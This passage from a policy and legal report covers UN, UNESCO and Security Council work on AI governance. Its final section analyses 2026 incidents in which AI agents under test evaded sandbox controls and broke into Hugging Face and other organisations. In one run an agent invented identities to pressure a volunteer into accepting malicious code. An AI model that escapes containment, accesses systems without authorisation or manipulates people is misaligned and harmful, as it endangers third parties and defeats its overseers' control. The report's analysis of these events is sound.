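| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Without a vote |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity | Without a vote |
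| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, an annex to Resolution 79/1 | Without a vote |
| December 2024 | Resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain | By recorded vote |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, on a scientific panel and a global dialogue | Without a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions |

The United States drafted the March 2024 resolution, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The British diplomat Kariuki credited it to American leadership at a later Security Council meeting (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). The resolution encourages governments to have AI systems tested and their risks managed throughout the systems' life. Its strictest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that nobody can operate in line with human rights law. China led the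 July resolution, which concerns the skills, data and infrastructure that developing countries need to use AI.

In September 2024, 39 experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres published the report *Governing AI for Humanity*. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Their proposals included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office within the UN. They did not recommend an international agency with powers of verification and enforcement, but thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

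The Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology adopted the same month, included both the panel and the dialogue. Its AI section left the details to later negotiations, which lasted almost a year.

### What the Panel and the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created both bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel must publish an annual report that is based on existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution does not give the Panel a right to test models or question companies.

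The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, lasting up to two days. It can discuss safety, human rights, open models and many other topics, but it cannot adopt rules. Its two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards.

Neither body received new money. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions if these are made public. Publishing donors' names helps outsiders spot conflicts of interest. However, the companies whose products the panel assesses are among the most likely donors. A panel that relies on donations may also find it hard to plan several years of work.

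Military AI is outside both mandates, and negotiators tightened this limit over successive drafts. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned only that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The third draft excluded military AI from the resolution, and the fourth, published in July 2025, extended the exclusion to the two bodies' activities.

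The Panel can describe a model's ability to find software flaws as a civilian risk, but it cannot assess how armed forces might use that ability. This limit is awkward for a scientific body because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can usually find them in an army's as well. The General Assembly's separate resolution on military AI has not created a scientific panel.

### UNESCO's duty to report

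UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, before any of these resolutions. The Recommendation says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI.

States have no legal duty to follow UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics. However, UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit each recommendation to their competent national authorities within about a year and to report on what they have done about it, in this case every four years.

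That duty is modest, since there is no penalty for a late report and a government could meet it by truthfully reporting that it had done nothing. It still requires an official in each country to find out what the national policy is, which is more than the Assembly's resolutions on AI require. The duty will soon stop applying to the United States, which has the most frontier developers and gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

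### The Panel's first report

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Panel's members came from more than 2,600 candidates. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs and published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but if they wait until it is clear, they may act too late.

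Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, pick out some of the figures. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, it grows by a factor of between

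2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

from one annual report to the next. The Panel can publish shorter briefs in between, and by the time world leaders met in September it had released one on that summer's breaches by AI agents.

The co-chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That choice is defensible for a new body with a powerful opponent, but it means a government can accept the whole report without changing its policies.

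### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* puts the figures at over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a minister.

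Before the meeting, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by three international lawyers, also found a split over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly mentioned human rights in their statements, but the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries), Türkiye and Japan did not. The analysis presents access to AI as the subject most likely to produce commitments.

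The chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation. Few governments would dispute these points. The summary is the chairs' own account, so no state has agreed to its wording.

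### September in New York

At the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France used its turn as president of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

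Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Bengio said frontier developers should need a licence (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

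The Security Council adopted nothing. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* had already noted that UN members disagreed about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. France argued in September that it should, because advanced AI spreads expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons.

### The American objections

The United States did not ask for a vote when the UN created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. A month later, it opposed global AI governance in a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote on the Panel's members, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against them. The US representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence",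 according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technology.

Neither of these two bodies can regulate anything, so the worry is wrong as a description of them, but it makes more sense as a prediction. Recommendations can become customary international law or lead to treaties. A government that wants neither has reason to object early, while its objection still counts as evidence that no custom exists. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made this point in September, telling the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

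The objection is also hard to reconcile with the "core missions" on the American list. If AI can help terrorists build a biological weapon, it is a matter of peace and security. But President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) contrasts this position with Xi Jinping's in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

### China and the developing countries

China accepts international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The UN suits China because each state has one vote in the Assembly and China can block any Council decision. China has also asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". But it is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. China's support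 for the UN in principle therefore doesn't show that it would let UN inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

For most developing countries, the urgent problem is too little AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes advanced chips and computing as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. The Group of 77 wants international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping the rules. The shortage is also partly a safety problem, because a country without its own experts can't check a foreign developer's claims.

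Russia takes a third view. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that the Russian delegate told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls, and that talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

### Preparing for May 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because the resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

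At that review the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel's members have terms until February 2029, but the Dialogue has no dates set after 2027. Both will lose their most prominent supporter when Guterres steps down after a decade as Secretary-General. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as coming at a critical moment for AI governance.

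### A state that agrees and does nothing

If a government joined the consensus on the March 2024 resolution and then bought a system that claims to identify future criminals from their faces, it would be disregarding the resolution's passage on AI that cannot be operated in line with human rights law. No court could hold the government liable for breaching the resolution, and the Assembly could respond only with another resolution.

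The government may still have broken the law. If it is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it must respect people's privacy and treat them equally, whatever technology it uses. A critic could cite the resolution to show that the government knew AI could violate these rights. A committee of experts reviews states' reports under the treaty, and people in some countries can complain to it, but its findings are not enforceable like a court judgment.

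A few lawyers would go slightly further. Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in 1955 that a state must at least consider the Assembly's recommendations in good faith. He was writing about South Africa's administration of what is now Namibia, where the Assembly had a supervisory role, so his argument is weaker for AI. Even on his view, a government could consider the resolution, explain why it was not following it, and still buy the system.

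If many governments behaved this way, the resolution also could not help create customary international law, because there would be no general practice to support it. Adoption without a vote makes this more likely, because a state can join a popular text without giving anything up, and there is no record of which states were committed to it and which merely kept quiet.

### A Resolution 1540 for AI

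The Security Council has once before written general rules to keep dangerous technology from private groups. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in 2004, requires every state to have "appropriate effective" laws against non-state actors making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control related materials, and a committee of the Council reviews the steps they have taken. The resolution bound even states that had never joined the treaties on these weapons.

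Existing international law already covers part of what Amodei proposed. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen is developing a biological weapon, and states must outlaw that whatever tool is used. The Biological Weapons Convention also forbids its member states from developing such weapons by any method. A further ban on using AI to develop them would mostly repeat these rules.

An AI version would add more if it required every state to make developers test before release whether frontier models could help with such weapons, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. It would bind all UN members at once, without ratification, but many governments would have to pass new laws before the duties applied to their developers.

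The Security Council probably has the legal power to impose AI rules on all countries. It has wide discretion over what counts as a threat to peace, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa to be one. Getting the rules adopted would be much harder, because the United States and Russia can each veto the text and both oppose international control of AI. Countries outside the Council might also resent 15 governments legislating for everyone, as some did with Resolution 1540.

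A narrower text would be more likely to pass. The United States initiated Resolution 1540, which targeted terrorists and smugglers rather than governments. It might also accept a duty on all states to punish the theft of model weights, since American companies own many of the most valuable ones. Such a text would not address the risk of losing control of a model, which was the main reason for September's meeting.

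Enforcement would remain weak even if the Security Council agreed to require more. The word "appropriate" would leave each government wide discretion, as it does in Resolution 1540. Sanctions for a breach would need a new Council decision, which the United States and China, the two states with the most frontier developers, could veto. The resolution would bind all member states, but the Council could enforce it mainly against those that don't build frontier models. It might still be useful if developers started moving to countries with no rules.

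### Does advice without power matter?

A panel with no powers, reporting to a forum with no powers, may still bring about change. The best evidence is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988 and which can't order anyone to do anything either. Its first report appeared in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992. Later reports informed the Paris Agreement of 2015 and many national targets.

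The IPCC's reports have also affected the law. In 2023 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what existing law required of states on climate change. The Court answered in 2025 that states had binding duties to protect the climate, and it relied on the IPCC's reports as the best available science. Its opinion was advisory, but national courts can cite it. The Assembly could ask a similar question about AI, and no state could veto the request.

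Scientific advice helped governments agree that they had a problem and gave courts and campaigners something to cite, but it did not make the large emitters cut emissions quickly. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. The IPCC also wasn't the only cause of the climate treaties, since public concern was already growing when it began.

The AI Panel works quite differently from the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line. That approval makes the summaries slow to produce but hard for governments to disown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for developing countries, puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to the AI Panel too, but richer countries refused. The Panel can therefore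 work faster and report unwelcome findings more freely, but governments that dislike those findings have less reason to feel committed to them. Independence from industry may be harder to maintain than independence from governments, because four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

Speed matters more for AI than it did for climate change in 1990. If AI agents' abilities keep doubling every few months, even the two years between the IPCC's first report and the climate convention would be a long wait. The AI Panel's best chance of influence is probably through bodies that already have legal powers. The European Commission, for instance, could cite the Panel's findings when deciding whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

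A lack of evidence may limit the Panel more than a lack of authority. Climate scientists could use public records from weather stations and ice cores, but the companies that build frontier models hold much of the information about them. The EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services now receive confidential reports on some of these models. If they gave the Panel summaries with the trade secrets removed, the Panel would depend less on what developers choose to publish.

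## The 2026 AI agent breaches under each framework

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision) acted against real organisations while OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were testing them. Most of the frameworks focus on a model's release, but none of these incidents began with one, so they show how far each framework also covers what happens inside a laboratory.

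### What happened

OpenAI had the most serious case, which it describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July it was testing how well several models could hack. The agents were supposed to have no access to the open internet, but they got around the controls and looked for the test's answers in other organisations' systems. From 10 July they worked their way into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release drove most of the activity. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

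The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Anthropic then reported that its models had accessed the systems of three unnamed organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the test environment was connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the model it was not. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

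AISI's incident was different because no agent escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer on a public software project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

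| Who ran the tests | Whom the agents reached | When | When the tester announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and some accounts on other services | Mainly 9–13 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations | From April | 30 July |
| AISI | Users of the software platform GitHub, among others | 25–28 July | 4 August |

The Hugging Face breach was one of several failures. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told California's Attorney General it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. In other cases, agents took data from Australian government websites and accessed employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

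### How the rules applied to the developers

| Framework | Did the developer have to prevent this? | Did it have to report it? | What could the authority do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes for models on the EU market; disputed for models still in testing | To the AI Office "without undue delay", if it was a serious incident | Since 2 August: demand information, test models, order changes and fine |
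| EU Code of Practice | Signatories agreed to keep risks from development and their own use acceptable | To the AI Office, within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach | Supervise the company more closely |
| California's SB 53 | Only as far as its own published framework promised | Within 15 days, but officials decided the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold | Sue a large developer that broke its framework |
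| Older California laws | Yes, in general terms, under the law on public nuisance and computer crime | No general duty | Seek court orders and penalties |
| US federal measures | No specific duty; computer crime law forbids intentional break-ins | No general duty on AI developers | Prosecute, if it could prove intent |
| UK law | No specific duty; computer crime law forbids knowing break-ins | No general duty on AI developers | Prosecute, if it could prove knowledge |
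| Framework Convention | No, because it binds states and is not in force | No | Nothing |
| UN resolutions | No | No | Make recommendations |

The Accord is not in the table because the companies signed it in September, after the incidents.

Safety rules encourage the kind of tests that went wrong. AISI and OpenAI both say they reduce a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. The EU Act requires adversarial testing, and the Code expects companies to give outside evaluators a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But Article 55 of the Act leaves providers to work out how to contain such tests.

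The incidents may help settle what counts as adequate containment. AISI admits that it had considered open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision. It now requires its testers to justify internet access each time and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. OpenAI is building more isolated test environments. Once the leading testers work this way, the Commission will find it easier to argue that a developer without such controls has not mitigated the risk.

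SB 53 gives California fewer grounds to act, because each developer chooses its own controls. The state would have to find a specific promise OpenAI broke.

Computer crime laws are older and broader, but legislators wrote them with human hackers in mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers intentional access without authorisation, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires the offender to know the access is unauthorised. OpenAI says no human directed the agents' actions. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that someone at the company knew what the agents were doing and meant it to continue.

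The Framework Convention might have applied if it had been in force and the United States had ratified it. Its research exclusion does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, and agents that can access people's birth dates and home addresses threaten their privacy.

### Reporting deadlines and what they miss

OpenAI says its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. If the reporting periods began on 20 July, the Code's five days ended on 25 July and California's 15 days would have ended on 4 August. New York's 72-hour limit, which does not take effect until 2027, would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have required it to disclose this sooner.

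Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. Stanciuc writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own monitoring detected the attack and that it then notified Hugging Face. The difference matters legally because these deadlines depend on what a company knew and when.

Reporting deadlines that start at discovery also do little when a company fails to notice or understand a problem. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or how important it was, and testing resumed within days. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, more than three months before the public heard of it. Such deadlines do not push companies to look for problems, so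 a separate duty to monitor tests is needed.

The event must also meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, and the company is not obviously critical infrastructure. To treat the breach as a serious incident under the Act, the Commission would probably have to rely on a violation of fundamental-rights law, such as data protection, or on its view that serious cybersecurity breaches count. The Code expressly includes such breaches, whereas SB 53 mostly requires injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore have to report an event to the EU within five days without having to report it to California, where it is based.

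It isn't clear how well the EU's reporting system worked. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who leads its work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. But *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told journalists on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. Both statements may be true, since the Commission does not have to pass confidential reports to Parliament.

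None of the AI frameworks required AISI to report its own incident, because it does not develop or sell frontier models. AISI told GitHub and other affected parties, and published its findings a week after it discovered the problem. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) dates AISI's statement to 4 August. AISI also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

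### Does the EU Act cover models still in testing?

Some lawyers believe that the Act did not reach these tests at all, reports Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. For the OpenAI case, their argument can be set out in steps:

1. The Act's duties for model providers apply to models placed on the EU market.
2. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market.
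3. OpenAI was testing a research model that it had never placed on the market.
4. The duties therefore did not apply to that model or to the test.

The first two steps follow closely from the text of Article 2, and the Commission would struggle to dispute them. The third is open to challenge, first on the facts. OpenAI described its research model as "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If customers in the EU could use it, the exclusion for pre-release work no longer covered tests of it. However, GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's agents reproduced one attack method and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

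The Commission could also argue that OpenAI had placed the research model on the market by using it internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the research organisation Apollo Research, sets out this argument. It relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its provider puts a system built on it into service. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An agent is arguably a system, because a model can do little as an agent without software around it.

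This theory fits a model that writes a company's software better than it fits one under test. Pistillo thinks the Act probably still doesn't cover research and testing done before a company starts using a model internally. The words "in the Union" are another obstacle if only staff in California used the model. The theory also depends partly on a recital, which cannot override an article.

Another possible reply is that Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. But the Act defines such testing as a way to gather data about a system outside a laboratory or simulation, which fits a deliberate choice better than an escape. AISI's tests, with internet access switched on, come closer to the definition, but AISI is not a provider.

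OpenAI might also rely on Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exclusion does not cover research aimed at products. He compares it with the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product research may take place in a full-scale factory. OpenAI says it runs these tests partly to decide which safeguards its products need, which sounds like product research, and the test conditions turned out to be poorly controlled. However, Pistillo notes that scientific research is interpreted broadly under the EU's privacy law and includes privately funded work and technological development.

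The opposing argument starts from Article 55 instead of the exclusions:

1. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks that may stem from those models' development, release or use.
2. Development includes testing, and the Code calls for safety measures along the entire model lifecycle.
3. OpenAI provides models with systemic risk in the EU.
4. OpenAI therefore had to control the risks of its tests.

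OpenAI could accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion. Article 55 concerns risks from models that the Act covers. If a company tests a model carelessly in March and sells it in Europe in June, the duty can reasonably apply to the March testing. But a prototype that never goes on sale has no later release to bring it under the Act. Pistillo therefore separates the question of what duties a provider has for a covered model before release from the question of whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

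The Commission's best answer is probably that the risk came as much from how OpenAI ran its tests as from the prototype. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently on the market, took part in the same incident, so weak containment also created a risk from that model. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

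No court has ruled on whether a test can amount to putting a model into service, whether an accidental escape ends the exclusion for testing, or whether Article 55 covers risks from a prototype that shares its test environment with a released model. The Act's wording favours OpenAI on the prototype alone, but its purpose favours the Commission, because a rule on loss of control would do little good if it applied only after release.

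### The Commission's inquiries

Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin describes. Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office had asked leading providers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

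On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and could open them in December or wait until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organisations. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and as of 6 December it had not announced an investigation.

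Even if the Act covers the tests, the timing complicates any fine. The main Hugging Face breach took place in July 2026, when providers' duties already applied but the article on fines did not. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct, so OpenAI could contest a fine for July alone. The Commission had also promised signatories of the Code some leniency until August. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission found that poor containment had continued after 2 August, or that a company had given misleading answers to its requests. The Commission could also order improvements without a fine.

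### The lawsuits in California

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company broke California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The group also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed or used an AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

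The new law removes one defence, but the group must still prove the rest of its case. For the computer crime claim, it must show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The group says OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May, which gives that allegation some support but does not show that OpenAI knew the agents would attack another company.

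The group also has to explain why it has the right to sue. California's computer crime law gives that right mainly to the owner of the affected computers or data, and the rule on autonomous AI refers to harm "to the plaintiff". Hugging Face would fit both descriptions more easily, but it has worked with OpenAI on the investigation and publicly thanked the company. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

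The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not have to show that the breach harmed his office. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. His complaint of 16 November asks the court to stop the harm, order the surrender of any profits from it and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would come to only

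80 × $2,500 = $200,000.

Counting each misled user would produce a far larger figure. Either way, the court order may matter more. Under nuisance law, a judge could require OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors its tests, which SB 53 does not do.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem at every major AI lab, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He has a point, as Anthropic and Meta have also reported breaches. But that would not excuse OpenAI if its testing was careless, and a court would look at OpenAI's own conduct, including what it did after the warning signs in May.

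Other states have gone less far. In August, fifteen of them demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI says it never released it. This matters because many of developers' duties begin at release.

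### Washington and London

The federal government's main public response came two months after the breach with the Accord, in which companies promised controls to stop their models from accessing other systems in unintended ways. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off two models because of a reported way around their safeguards. No comparable order against OpenAI has become public, although its agents had broken into another company. Export controls would have been poorly suited anyway, since OpenAI was running the research model on its own systems and had no foreign customers for it.

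In the UK, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked him to say by 18 September which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether he thought they were adequate. Her letter did not mention the incident at AISI, a British public body whose agents targeted members of the public during tests it ran itself.
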